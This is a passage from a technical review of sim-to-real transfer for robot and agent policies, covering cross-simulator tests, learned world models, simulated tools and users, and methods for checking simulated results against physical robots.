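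The relevant comparison depends on what the developer knows beforehand. A developer who picked one of the three simulators at random could expect about 22% success in MuJoCo, and joint training would more than double that. One who had already chosen Isaac Gym would gain nine successes in 140 attempts from joint training. That gain is only about one standard error even if the attempts were independent, and learning a single extra motion could account for all of it. Joint training also took 5.0 seconds per iteration, compared with 2.1 for Isaac Gym alone, so the Isaac Gym policy could have trained for more than twice as many iterations in the same time.

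Adding a simulator to training does not always help. Policies trained in both Isaac Sim and Genesis succeeded in 10.0% of MuJoCo attempts, slightly fewer than with Genesis alone. In Isaac Gym, they succeeded in 40.0% of attempts, compared with 14.3% and 4.3% for policies trained in only one of the two simulators. The policy trained in all three simulators scored 92.9% in Isaac Gym, slightly below the 100% scored by the policy trained only there.

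Lei and colleagues compared joint training with training in one simulator after another, on five motions. Policies that went through three simulators in turn did worse than those that went through two, by 10.7% in Isaac Gym and 0.6% in Genesis, even though they had trained in both. The researchers attribute this to the policy forgetting what it learned in the previous simulator as it adapts to a new one.

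### Why randomising parameters is not enough

Developers often randomise masses, friction coefficients and motor strengths during training, but this changes only the numbers in the engine's equations, not the equations themselves. The rule T(s′ | s, a, ξ) gives the next state s′ from the current state s, the action a and the parameters ξ. Randomisation samples many values of ξ, but another engine may use a rule that no value of ξ can reproduce.

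The square friction limit is an example. If a developer varies μ between 0.5 and 1.5, the robot trains on both slippery and rough floors, but on all of them friction can be 41% stronger along the diagonal than along the axes. A policy that learns to push off diagonally gets this advantage in every training episode. Likewise, randomising μ in the model that makes sliding feet hover changes the height of the gap but doesn't close it. In Jakobi's terms, the developer has varied the base set and left an implementation aspect fixed.

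Randomisation can still help indirectly, since a policy that tolerates a wide range of friction may also tolerate an odd friction law. Lei and colleagues tested this on one motion, named Kobe. Policies trained with randomised parameters in either Isaac Gym or Isaac Sim succeeded in 10% of MuJoCo attempts. A policy trained in both simulators without randomisation also succeeded in 10%, but its average position error was 178 millimetres, compared with 296 and 273 for the other two. Adding Genesis as a third training simulator raised success to 100%.

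This supports the claim only weakly. It covers one motion, and policies trained in two simulators succeeded no more often than those trained with randomisation. The results also omit single-simulator policies trained without randomisation on this motion, so they don't show how much randomisation helped. The Isaac Gym policy with randomised parameters succeeded in every Genesis attempt, which suggests that the failure in MuJoCo was not a general inability to cope with new physics.

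### The theorem and its assumption

Lei and colleagues also offer a proof that a mixture of simulators has a smaller gap to reality than any one of them. For simulator i, let Δᵢ be the largest distance, over all states and actions, between its distribution of next states and the real one. They show that a policy's expected return in the simulator differs from its real return by at most CΔᵢ. The constant C is larger when rewards further in the future count for more, and when the policy's value changes more sharply between nearby states. For a mixture, the bound is Cε, where ε is the mixture's own largest distance.

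The proof then assumes that, with the best possible weights, ε is smaller than every Δᵢ, meaning that reality lies closer to some mixture than to any single simulator. The mixture's upper bound is then lower, but its actual gap may still be larger, because a single simulator's gap can be well below its bound. To rule this out, the proof states that some policies come arbitrarily close to the bound for a single simulator. That may be true of a rich enough set of policies, but the theorem claims to hold for any set.

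The assumption is also stronger than it looks, because mixing deterministic engines lowers the worst error only if they go wrong in different situations. Opposite errors in the same situation don't cancel, though the paper's diagram suggests they could by placing reality among the simulators. If a foot really slips 2 centimetres and the two engines predict 1 and 3, an equal mixture predicts 1 half the time and 3 the other half, so its average error is still 1 centimetre. If instead one engine is a centimetre off only when feet slide and the other only when they land, the mixture is half a centimetre off on average in both cases.

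The mixture in the theorem also picks a simulator at random again at every time step, whereas in PolySim's training each simulated robot stays in one engine. The experiments are therefore better evidence for joint training than the proof is. Lei and colleagues also ran jointly trained policies on a real G1, but those policies had been trained with randomised parameters too.

### Transfers with small gaps

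Other policies for the same robot have moved between engines with little loss. *UniLab* tested G1 policies in both directions between MuJoCoUni, which runs MuJoCo, and another engine, MotrixSim. Success stayed at 100% on walking, dancing and a flip off a wall, with small losses on the shuttle run. UniLab's developers built one interface for the two engines, and some of its tasks randomise parameters during training, which may explain the contrast with PolySim. The engines may also be more alike.

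The success rates also miss some differences, because UniLab counts an attempt as successful if it isn't stopped early. On the wall flip, the average joint position error rose by 33% in one direction and 44% in the other, but the success rate didn't change. A tester who needs precise movement would want to report both measures.

UniLab's settings for the same walking task also differ between engines. The task multiplies the policy's actions by 0.25 in MuJoCoUni and by 0.5 in MotrixSim, and it ends an episode when the robot tilts past 25 degrees in MuJoCoUni or 35 degrees in MotrixSim. A fair swap has to keep the policy's original action scale and apply the same failure rule in both engines. The engines also differ in which parameters they can randomise. For example, MuJoCoUni can vary rotor inertia, but MotrixSim's interface doesn't offer this. When an engine lacks an option, UniLab usually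 skips it and logs the omission, so two policies trained in different engines from the same list of randomised parameters may have trained with different amounts of variation.

In *Pose-Agnostic Robotic Functional Grasping via Observation-Action Canonicalization* (2026), a robot-arm policy trained in PhysX to pick up mugs by the handle kept strong performance in Newton without retraining. The Newton version simplified some of the physical shapes, and once both gripper pads touched the handle, a standard routine rather than the policy performed the lift. The experiment therefore tests whether the policy can reach the handle and close the gripper at the right moment, but not whether it can keep hold of the mug. Holding an object was the task on which the engines in Erez and colleagues' comparison needed such different time steps.

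## Policies trained inside a learned simulator

The engines compared so far compute motion from equations that people wrote. A *learned simulator*, often called a *world model*, is a neural network trained on recordings to predict the next state from the recent states and the latest action. The training program feeds each prediction back in as the newest state, gets another action from the policy, and repeats. The policy can practise this way for thousands of simulated episodes without using the original environment, which helps when the original is slow, costly or easily damaged.

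### Why errors build up

Each prediction becomes the input for the next one, so errors carry forward. Suppose every step adds a new error of size δ and multiplies the existing error by g. After n steps, the total is

eₙ = δ(1 + g + g² + … + gⁿ⁻¹).

If g is 0.99, the total error never exceeds 100δ. If g is 1.01, it reaches about 170δ after 100 steps and 5,250δ after 400. Real networks are less regular than this, but two simulators with the same one-step error can still accumulate very different errors over a long run. Errors can also produce a predicted state unlike any in the recordings, which is likely to make the network's next prediction worse.

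When a simulated can flew out of a basket in PhysX, researchers traced the fault to one threshold and changed it. Faults in a learned simulator are harder to isolate because its rules are spread over perhaps a million parameters, each of which affects many predictions. A tester can't find a flaw by reading the parameters, or easily fix one without changing other predictions. Policies still exploit the flaws, because the simulation optimisation bias applies to learned simulators as it does to any other. Testers mostly have to compare the whole simulator with the environment it imitates.

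### A learned copy of a shooting game

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent inside a learned version of a scenario from the shooting game Doom. The player has to dodge fireballs that monsters throw from across a room. The score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and an average above 750 counts as solving the task.

In "World Models", Ha and Schmidhuber first recorded 10,000 games of random play. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and a second learned to predict the next frame's 64 numbers and whether the player would die. They then trained a controller with only 1,088 parameters entirely on the second network's predictions.

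In early runs, the controller learned to move in ways that stopped the monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed. Its input also included the prediction network's internal state, which is like letting a player read the game engine's memory.

The prediction network outputs a probability distribution, and a setting called *temperature* controls how much randomness goes into drawing the next frame from it. Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller at five temperatures and averaged its score over 100 real games:

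| Temperature | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 | 1,893 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 | 1,864 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 | 277 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 | −21 |

At the lowest temperature, the controller survived almost the full minute in the learned game but did slightly worse in the real one than random play, which averages 210. It needed no trick to survive in the learned game, because with so little randomness the network never switched to the outcome in which a fireball forms, so the monsters never fired, whatever the player did.

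Raising the temperature works much like the random variation Jakobi added to his simulators, because it makes the learned game's quirks too unreliable to use. It also makes the learned game harder than the real one, which explains the negative gap at 1.15. At 1.30, both scores fell. Ha and Schmidhuber suggest tuning the temperature, but if a developer tunes it using real-game scores, the real game is no longer a held-out implementation.

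### The Robotic World Model audit

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, November 2026) examined a much more recent system, the Robotic World Model. Li, Krause and Hutter published it in 2025 for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot with 12 motorised joints. Their network takes the last 32 states and joint commands and predicts the state a fiftieth of a second later. Each state has 45 numbers, such as joint angles and body speed. Policies train on sequences of 100 predicted steps, or two seconds.

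Singh, an independent researcher working mostly on a 2017 laptop, rebuilt the network and confirmed that its outputs, losses and gradients matched the released code exactly. Singh then trained new copies on the only recording in the release, 200 seconds of simulated walking. For an outside test, Singh built a model of the robot in MuJoCo. The original researchers' policy, used there as a reference agent, fell in only 1 of 80 episodes.

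Policies trained in three of the rebuilt simulators fell in all 80 MuJoCo episodes, but in at most one of 512 imagined episodes inside the simulators. A policy trained in the released model fell in 10% of its MuJoCo episodes. Its imagined reward was 2.07, compared with 3.79 to 5.13 for the other three, so a developer who chose by imagined reward would have picked a policy that fell in every MuJoCo episode.

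### Why the policies fell

The recording contains no falls, so the part of the network that predicts the end of an episode had no examples to learn from. When Singh gave the rebuilt simulators the true history of robots that would fall within 0.2 seconds, the simulators predicted the fall in at most 12% of cases. A policy training in such a simulator therefore receives almost no penalty for falling.

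The policies also strayed from the training data. Their imagined states and commands were 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from it as those of the original researchers' policy, compared with 1.9 times for the policy trained in the released model. Only 12.8% of the walking speeds and turning rates used in policy training were close to any in the recording.

A common defence is to train several predictors and subtract a penalty from the reward wherever they disagree. Singh rebuilt the simulator with five predictors, but one policy trained in it stood still and another fell in every episode. Part of the difficulty is that disagreement in the released model greatly understates the size of errors, although it ranks them well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 at 100 steps. Singh had to multiply the disagreement by 6.6 to cover 68% of outcomes one step ahead and by 31 at 100 steps, so no single penalty weight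 can be right for the whole episode.

The penalty can create a new loophole. Singh trained another simulator on 6 million steps from the MuJoCo model, including data from policies that fell. As a policy trained inside this simulator, the imagined episodes shrank from 228 steps to 1. The policy had learned to end each episode immediately, because the penalty outweighed any reward it could get by walking. Singh later found that the simulator had badly scaled inputs and too little training, so we can't tell from this experiment whether broader data would solve the problem.

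### Checks that did not predict walking

Developers usually test a learned simulator one step ahead, starting from a true recorded state. Singh compared two ways of training the network. *Teacher forcing* gives it the true previous state at every step, while *rollout training* makes it continue from its own predictions for eight steps. On recordings that neither version had seen, the error of teacher forcing relative to rollout training was:

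| Steps ahead | 1 | 24 | 100 | 368 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative error | 0.90 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 5.0 |

Someone choosing by a one-step test would therefore pick the version with twice the error over the two seconds a policy trains on. The growth of small errors explains the reversal. Over two seconds, networks trained to predict a single step multiplied a small error by about 3.4, while those trained on eight of their own predicted steps shrank it to about 42%.

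Compression also looked less harmful in one-step tests than over longer predictions. Singh tested a rebuilt network with 30% of its weights removed. It kept 90% of its advantage over a baseline that predicts no change when tested one step ahead, but only 39% at 100 steps.

Measuring further ahead assesses prediction better, but it didn't show which simulators produce walking policies. Singh fine-tuned the released model on MuJoCo data, trained policies in 18 of the fine-tuned copies, and scored them by how closely each robot followed its commanded speed. Fall rates alone can mislead, since policies from two heavily compressed simulators avoided falling only by never moving.

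All 18 copies predicted MuJoCo's motion better than the released model did, both one and eight steps ahead, but policies trained in 13 of them failed to walk. Twenty small updates at the original learning rate were enough to cause this failure. The three copies with the lowest one-step error all produced policies that failed. Across the released model and its 18 copies, models with lower eight-step error tended to produce policies that walked worse.

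### Running a known policy inside the simulator

The most promising check reverses the usual comparison. Singh took the original researchers' policy, which already walked in MuJoCo, and ran it inside each learned simulator. How well it followed commands there had a rank correlation of 0.79 with how well newly trained policies later walked. Disagreement among the five predictors during the same run predicted this slightly better, at 0.84.

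This check also revealed a flaw in a simulator that looked good on prediction error. One network trained on the 6 million MuJoCo steps had lower prediction error than the released model at 1, 8 and 100 steps ahead. But when Singh ran the known policy in this network, 39% of the imagined episodes ended in a fall, compared with none in the released model.

The correlations come from a secondary analysis, and Singh's main planned comparisons, between prediction error and two other checks, were inconclusive. All 19 simulators in the ranking came from the released model, so the check may measure only how far fine-tuning has moved each copy from the simulator in which the known policy learned. The check also requires a trusted policy, which a team building its first simulator may not have.

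The audit covers one robot with one trotting gait on flat ground. The recordings were simulated, Singh built the test physics by hand, and nothing ran on hardware. The policies trained only briefly, and in the main comparison of compressed simulators, even the best policies fell in 31% to 45% of episodes. The audit is strong evidence that low prediction error is not enough to show that a simulator is good for training policies, but much weaker evidence for any particular replacement measure.

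### Training against a policy that seeks errors

A learned simulator is usually trained to reduce its average error over recorded states, but a policy can repeatedly return to the state where that error is largest. Suppose a simulator models a robot's movement correctly in 99% of situations but lets it gain speed by leaning in a way no real robot could. A policy that keeps leaning that way can earn most of its reward from the 1% of situations the simulator gets wrong.

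Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, propose training the simulator against the policy that exposes its largest error. If M is the real environment, M̂ the learned one, and V the total reward a policy π can expect, with later rewards counting for less, the aim is

min over M̂ of max over π of |V(π, M) − V(π, M̂)|.

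In this two-player game, one player looks for the policy whose value differs most between the two environments, and the other adjusts the simulator to reduce that difference. The game uses the absolute difference because a simulator can also undervalue a good policy, so that training never finds it.

Nobody can try every policy to find the worst one, so Dann and colleagues use a second network, the *critic*, to measure the simulator's errors in single transitions. They prove that finding the worst policy then becomes an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem in which the reward is the error the critic measures. The policy trained on this reward, called the adversary, learns to reach the states where the simulator is most wrong, and the developer collects real data there and trains the simulator on it. In their experiments, this cut prediction error in the regions that matter for the policy's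 value by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2, and policies trained only in simulation came close to the best real performance.

Ha and Schmidhuber had already suggested a simpler loop, in which the trained policy plays the real game and the simulator learns from the new recordings. The adversary can also find errors that the current policy hasn't yet used. For ANYmal D, the adversary might have supplied the falls missing from the data. But collecting that data means making the robot fall, which a learned simulator is partly meant to avoid.

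### Language models that play the part of tools

A language model can also serve as a learned simulator by writing what a tool might return, given the tool's description and the calls so far. Li, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, use this method to train agents without building the tools. *GTM* (2025) describes a model made specifically to imitate tools, because calls to outside services slow training considerably. According to *CM2* (2026), simulation by language models has become the dominant way to train agents to use tools.

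A simulator can get details wrong that an agent will learn from. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compares simulated versions of 14 tools from Lark, a workplace app, with 50 recorded interactions with the real tools. Half of those interactions had failed. For each one, the researchers rebuilt the exact state before the call, so a different response could only come from the tool's logic.

A simulator based only on the tools' documentation returned generic error messages instead of the service's specific codes and formats. A version built from observations of the tools' behavior scored about three times as high on two measures of text similarity. An agent trained on the generic messages could learn to recover from errors that the real service never reports in that form. Measuring how much this would reduce the agent's success requires running it with the real tools.

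### Language models that play the part of users

In a conversation, the user is part of the assistant's environment because the user's replies determine what the assistant sees next. Many developers therefore train and test assistants with a language model playing the user.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues replaced such simulated users with 451 people on τ-bench, a benchmark of 165 customer-service tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. The simulated users were more polite and gave more information at once. When GPT-4o played the user, only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's.

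The agent in this experiment didn't train with any of these simulators, so the difference mostly shows that simulated users are easier to serve. An agent that did train with them might lose the same 14 points without depending on their quirks.

The difference also varies with the tasks and the people. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 τ-bench tasks on which a GPT-4o agent averaged 50% with a simulated user. With participants in the United States, it averaged 45.2%. Its success rate with people rose to 30.8% on the tasks it had always failed with the simulated user, and fell to 39.0% on those where it had succeeded 60% of the time. Part of the rise is probably luck, since an agent that fails a task in all five selection runs may well succeed in a sixth. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of attempts with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4%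 with speakers of African American Vernacular English, so one group of people can't represent all users.

To find out whether training creates dependence, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of one small assistant with different simulated users. Some were ordinary language models with instructions to role-play a person. Another had been fine-tuned on messages that real people had sent to chatbots. The same language-model judges scored every conversation, here out of 100:

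| Simulated user in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with role-player | Trained with fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned user | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Held-out fine-tuned user | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

The untrained assistant is a natural reference agent. Its score is 7.4 points lower with the held-out user than with the role-player, while the score of the assistant trained with the role-player drops by 15.5 points. The extra 8.1-point drop suggests that about 40% of the trained assistant's 20-point gain depended on the role-player. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user kept its whole gain with the held-out user. The held-out user was trained on different conversations from the fine-tuned user, but both sets came from the same collection project, so the two simulated users may behave alike in some ways.

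Suh and colleagues then asked 283 people to do writing tasks with pairs of assistants and choose the better reply at each turn. People preferred the assistant trained with the role-player to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. They preferred the one trained with the fine-tuned user 58.1% of the time. This test replaced both the simulated user and the judges with people, so some of the apparent benefit of training with the role-player may have come from pleasing the judges.

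Using a stronger language model to role-play the user did not significantly improve results on a separate benchmark built from real conversations, but a larger fine-tuned simulated user did help. Evidently, the simulated user's replies need to resemble what people write, not just be fluent.

The temperature effect from the Doom experiment also appears with simulated users. *LOGIGEN* (2026) reports training one agent with a simulated user at temperature 0.1 and another at 1.0. The agent with the more predictable user earned higher rewards in training but did worse on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. More varied or realistic simulated users may help for the same reason. In *MIMESIS* (2026), agents trained with a simulator that had learned 13 behaviors of real users beat agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the simulated user. They did so under all nine user models that neither group had trained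 with. Those nine were language models, so the result doesn't replace a test with people.

A smaller drop in score between simulated users can also be misleading. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) tests agents with both strong and weak simulated users. On τ²-bench, the scores of small agents trained with weak users dropped less between the strong user and the weak one, but only because they started lower with the strong user. These agents did no better with the weak user than the other agents did.

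## Checking against the physical robot

A physical robot runs none of a simulator's physics code, so unlike a second simulator, it can't share the simulator's bugs. People usually also want the policy to work on the robot, so a failure there matters whatever caused it.

The cause of a failure is harder to find on the physical robot than after a swap between simulators. The robot's cameras return noisier images, its motors receive commands after a delay, and no physics engine models its friction and contact exactly. These differences all appear at once, and a tester can't switch them off one by one or replay an episode exactly. The robot's parts also wear, so two blocks of runs with the same policy can give different results. A gripper pad, for example, may be smoother on the fiftieth run than on the first. Success is also hard to attribute to any one remedy when the training combined several,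 as it did in Lei and colleagues' demonstration on a real G1.

### Agents that slid along walls

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, studied agents that steer a small wheeled robot, LoCoBot, to a goal given as a distance and a direction. An agent can move forward 25 centimetres, turn 30 degrees or stop, and it succeeds if it stops within 20 centimetres of the goal. The researchers trained nine agents by reinforcement learning in the Habitat simulator, with different sensors and simulator settings.

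They then scanned a laboratory room with cardboard obstacles in three layouts and loaded the scans into Habitat. Each agent made the same five trips through each layout three times, both in simulation and on the robot. The 405 real trips took 40.5 hours.

In Habitat, an agent that hit a wall slid along it, whereas the real robot stops when its bumper touches something. Some agents learned to take shortcuts by driving into an obstacle and sliding past it. One of the two scores, SPL, rewarded this further. It gives a failed trip 0 and a successful trip more credit for a shorter path. Habitat measured each step as a straight line from start to finish, even if that line went through the obstacle, so some paths were measured as shorter than the shortest possible route.

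To measure how well simulation predicted reality, Kadian and colleagues calculated the ordinary Pearson correlation across the agents and called it the *Sim2Real Correlation Coefficient*:

SRCC = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √[Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(rᵢ − r̄)²],

where sᵢ is agent i's average score in simulation, rᵢ is its average score on the robot, and s̄ and r̄ are the means over all agents. It is 1 if the real scores rise in a perfect straight line with the simulated ones, and near 0 if the two have no linear relationship.

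| | Sliding on | Sliding off |
|---|---|---|
| SRCC for success rate | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| SRCC for SPL | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs of agents in the wrong order (by SPL) | 9 of 36 | 5 of 36 |

Both columns cover the same agents and the same real trips, and only the sliding rule in the test simulator differs. With sliding on, all but one agent succeeded on nearly every simulated trip, so their simulated success rates barely differed even though their real ones varied widely.

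With only nine agents, both correlations are imprecise. The usual 95% confidence interval is about −0.55 to 0.75 for the correlation of 0.18, and about 0.41 to 0.97 for the correlation of 0.844. Kadian and colleagues also used the same nine agents to choose the second setting as the best of 22 combinations of sliding and motion noise, which inflates its correlation somewhat. Testing the chosen setting on new agents would remove this bias.

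It is less clear how much any one agent depended on sliding. The three agents that trained with sliding averaged an SPL of 0.61 on the robot, against 0.55 for the six that trained without it, although Kadian and colleagues write that policies which exploit sliding fail disastrously there. Turning sliding off in the simulated laboratory lowered the first group's average SPL by 0.20 and the second group's by 0.13. The second group can serve as reference agents, and its drop suggests that about two thirds of the first group's drop came from the test becoming harder. The remaining 0.07 may be learned dependence, though the first group also differed in having trained without motion noise.

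Other simulators, including DeepMind Lab and MINOS, also let agents slide by default, so moving the agents to one of these might not have exposed the shortcut as the robot did. In response to the finding, *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020) turned sliding off so that agents could not exploit it in simulation.

### Learning which behaviors carry over

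Kadian and colleagues could fix their simulator because they had found the setting that caused the problem. In *Crossing the Reality Gap* (2013), Mouret, Koos and Doncieux describe a method that doesn't require knowing the cause. They used a four-legged robot with eight motors, whose gait depended on two numbers. An evolutionary algorithm used the Bullet physics engine to search for the gait that covered the most ground in 10 seconds. Over ten searches, the best gaits averaged 1,294 millimetres in simulation and 411 on the robot. The standard deviation on the robot was 425 millimetres, so some gaits transferred far better than others.

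Because only two numbers varied, the researchers could map the whole range with 5,500 runs in simulation and 5,500 on the robot. The simulation had four separate regions of fast gaits, while the robot seemed to have only one. Still, many gaits covered more than 900 millimetres in both. The simulator was accurate for some gaits and badly wrong for others.

Their *transferability approach* uses a few real trials to learn where the simulator is accurate. A *transferability function* predicts how closely the robot's real path will match its simulated path, based on the distance covered, the average height of the robot's center, and its final heading in simulation. The search looks for gaits that are fast in simulation and likely to match. Every 20 generations, it picks the gait that differs most from the others, tries it on the real robot, and updates the prediction. At the end, the researchers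 take the fastest gait whose predicted match is above a chosen level.

One could instead use the real trials to predict the distance itself, but Mouret and colleagues argue that this is harder, because the prediction would have to reproduce the mechanics of a walking robot. A simple rule may be enough to predict a mismatch. For example, a limit on height will exclude a simulated robot that leaps unrealistically high whenever it hits the ground.

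With about ten robot trials per search, the approach found gaits that walked significantly farther on the robot than those found by any alternative tested. The alternatives included searching directly on the robot with 20 trials, and adjusting a simulated gait on the robot over ten further steps. *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (2013) reports a gait from this approach that walked about 1.1 metres on the robot, close to its simulated distance. The best possible gait covered about 1.5 metres, so the approach gave up some speed to find gaits that the simulator could predict accurately.

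The approach avoids flaws without identifying them, but it can still give a tester clues about what they are. If the predicted mismatch is large wherever the feet slip, friction is one of the most likely causes.

### Ranking policies in simulation

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, worked in the opposite direction, testing policies trained on data from real robots in simulated copies of the robots' workplaces. The resulting benchmark, SIMPLER, includes the block-stacking task that Jiang and colleagues later audited. To build the copies, Li and colleagues tuned the simulated motors until recorded commands moved the arm along nearly the same path as in reality. They also put photographs of the real background behind the scene and copied real textures onto the objects.

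They wanted the simulator to put policies in the right order, even if the success rates were off. To measure this, they defined the *mean maximum rank violation*:

MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| × [1 if the simulator puts i and j in the wrong order, otherwise 0],

where Rᵢ is policy i's real success rate and N is the number of policies. Suppose three policies succeed 80%, 75% and 30% of the time on the robot. A simulator that swaps the top two has an MMRV of about 0.03, and one that swaps the bottom two has an MMRV of 0.30. A rank correlation would treat the two mistakes as equal.

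For six policies on three groups of tasks, SIMPLER's average MMRV was 0.056 and its average Pearson correlation was 0.924. Ranking the same policies by how well they predicted the actions in recorded demonstrations gave an MMRV of 0.375 and a correlation of 0.308. Zhou and colleagues report that the ranking of five models in their repaired physics engine also followed the ranking on a real robot.

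SIMPLER also predicted a weakness that nobody had yet tested on hardware. In simulation, the Octo-Base policy failed every attempt when the arm had its original colors but succeeded in 29.3% of attempts with one of the corrected versions. Another policy, RT-1-X, was less sensitive to the arm's colors. Li and colleagues then wrapped the real arm in gift paper, and Octo-Base was again the more sensitive of the two.

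A simulator can rank policies correctly and still get their success rates badly wrong. Li and colleagues tested three policies on opening and closing drawers, varying how closely the simulated scene resembled the real one. Five of the seven versions had the same MMRV, 0.087, but their average error in success rate ranged from 20 to 33 percentage points. Even the best version was off by 13.6 points. A simulator with errors this large may be good enough for choosing between policies, but not for deciding whether one is reliable enough to use.

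SIMPLER evaluated policies trained on real data, which could not have learned the simulator's flaws. A high correlation between simulated and real performance for such policies therefore doesn't show that the simulator can rank policies trained inside it. Kadian and colleagues did evaluate agents in the simulator they were trained in. A tester should measure the correlation on policies trained in the same way as the one under test.

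The choice of measure also matters. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) warns that Pearson correlation is unstable when the policies have similar real success rates. Like *SimFoundry* (2026), it also reports MMRV. *H2RBench* (2026) calculates its correlations over 16 method-task pairs, because the four methods on each task are too few for a stable ranking. But when tasks are pooled, a simulator that only distinguishes easy tasks from hard ones may have a high correlation even if it ranks the methods wrongly within each task. *H2RBench* also reports MMRV for each task, which would reveal these errors.

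### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

To estimate one policy's success rate, a tester can use a small number of real trials to correct a large number of simulated ones. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this with a method from statistics called *prediction-powered inference*. In its simplest form, the estimate is

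(1/N) Σ fⱼ + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ).

The first term is the average score in N simulated runs. The second covers n setups that the tester has run both in simulation and on the physical robot, where Yᵢ is the real score and fᵢ the simulated one. This term equals the transfer gap with its sign reversed.

Suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulated runs. In 50 other setups, each tested both in simulation and on the robot, it succeeds 78% of the time in simulation and 60% on the robot. The simulator overstates success by 18 points in these setups, so the corrected estimate of the policy's success rate on the robot is 62%.

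The correction is unbiased if the tester picks the real setups at random, but it adds uncertainty of its own. Simulation helps only if the differences Yᵢ − fᵢ vary less than the real scores do, which requires

ρ > σ_f / (2σ_Y),

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated scores across setups, and σ_f and σ_Y are their standard deviations. If both scores vary equally, ρ has to exceed 0.5. This is a different correlation from Kadian and colleagues', which compares policies. A simulator may rank ten policies correctly and still be unable to predict which objects one of them will drop.

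Badithela and colleagues tested two policies that pick up objects, using about 120 real objects and 60 paired trials per estimate:

| Policy and test | Correlation | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy, varied objects | 0.72 | over 25% |
| π0, varied objects and four starting positions | 0.59 | over 20% |
| π0, without the hardest starting position | −0.05 | none |

In the last test, π0 did well from all three remaining positions, and the simulator could not predict the small differences that were left. For the diffusion policy, each trial averaged five attempts with one object, so 60 trials took 300 attempts on the robot.

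A saving of 20% to 25% means that 50 real trials combined with simulation are as informative as about 63 to 67 real trials alone. Running more simulations helps only up to a point, because the uncertainty in the paired differences remains. Better pairing can reduce that uncertainty. Badithela and colleagues gave the policy the same random seed in simulation and on the real robot, and averaged 20 simulated runs with starting positions that varied within a 2-centimetre square around the real one.

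*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the same kind of correction to fine manipulation, using graded scores instead of success or failure. *AutoEval* (2025) tries to reduce the human work in real trials by automating them, and compares both its automated trials and SIMPLER with trials run by people.

### Training with random forces

Randomising a simulator's parameters is the standard way to prepare a policy for a real robot. Valassakis, Ding and Johns (2020), in *Crossing the Gap*, compared it with something much simpler, which is to leave the parameters fixed and push the simulated robot and objects with random forces at every time step. They trained policies in MuJoCo for a seven-jointed arm and ran them on the real arm without further training. These are the success rates of policies that act only on the current observation:

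| Variation in training | Reaching, simulated | Reaching, real | Pushing, simulated | Pushing, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 19% | 100% | 19% |
| Random parameters | 99% | 62% | 55% | 33% |
| Random forces | 100% | 86% | 100% | 81% |
| Random forces, noisy and delayed observations | 99% | 71% | 64% | 38% |

On a third task, tilting a plate to slide an object to a target, training with random forces produced one success in seven attempts on the real robot, and the other three methods produced none. Policies with a memory, which could in principle adapt to the real dynamics, mostly did worse than policies without one.

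Valassakis and colleagues conclude that training with random forces did no worse than training with random parameters when there was little time for tuning, but they name no clear winner. Tuning the random parameters (56 for reaching and 67 for pushing) took days, while tuning the forces took a few hours. Each success rate on the real robot for reaching and pushing comes from 21 attempts, so the difference in reaching (18 successes against 13) could be chance. The difference in pushing is larger, but much of it already existed in simulation, where the policy trained with random parameters succeeded only 55% of the time. That policy's success rate fell by 22 percentage points from simulation to the robot, and the rate for the policy trained with random forces fell by 19.

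The random forces prevented most of the failures, even though they corrected no error in the simulator. A policy that must recover from random pushes practices in many states it would otherwise never reach. Wrong friction or a slow motor will also take it into unfamiliar states. This suggests that many of the original failures came from a general inability to cope with small deviations rather than from one wrong parameter.

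When a policy trained with random pushes works on the robot and one trained without them fails, the second policy may be brittle in general. It may also depend on a specific quirk of the simulator, because random pushes during training would spoil a trick that needs precise timing. One way to investigate is to apply small random forces to the second policy in the original simulator. If it fails there too, brittleness alone could explain its failure on the robot. If it copes well, a specific difference between simulator and robot becomes more likely.

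The last row of the table is weak evidence about sensing. Adding noise and delay to the observations made results on the physical robot worse, but Valassakis and colleagues suspect that the ranges needed more tuning.

### Spending 50 hardware runs

A tester with a budget of 50 runs should first do everything that simulation allows, including perturbation tests and a swap to another engine. The hardware runs can then go in this order:

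| Runs | What to run | What a bad result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Recorded motor commands | Wrong joint order, motor settings or delay |
| 6 | A scripted controller | A setup that is harder for any agent |
| 30 | The policy, from randomly drawn starts | A transfer gap |
| 2 | One of the recorded motions again, halfway through the policy's runs and after them | Wear or drift |
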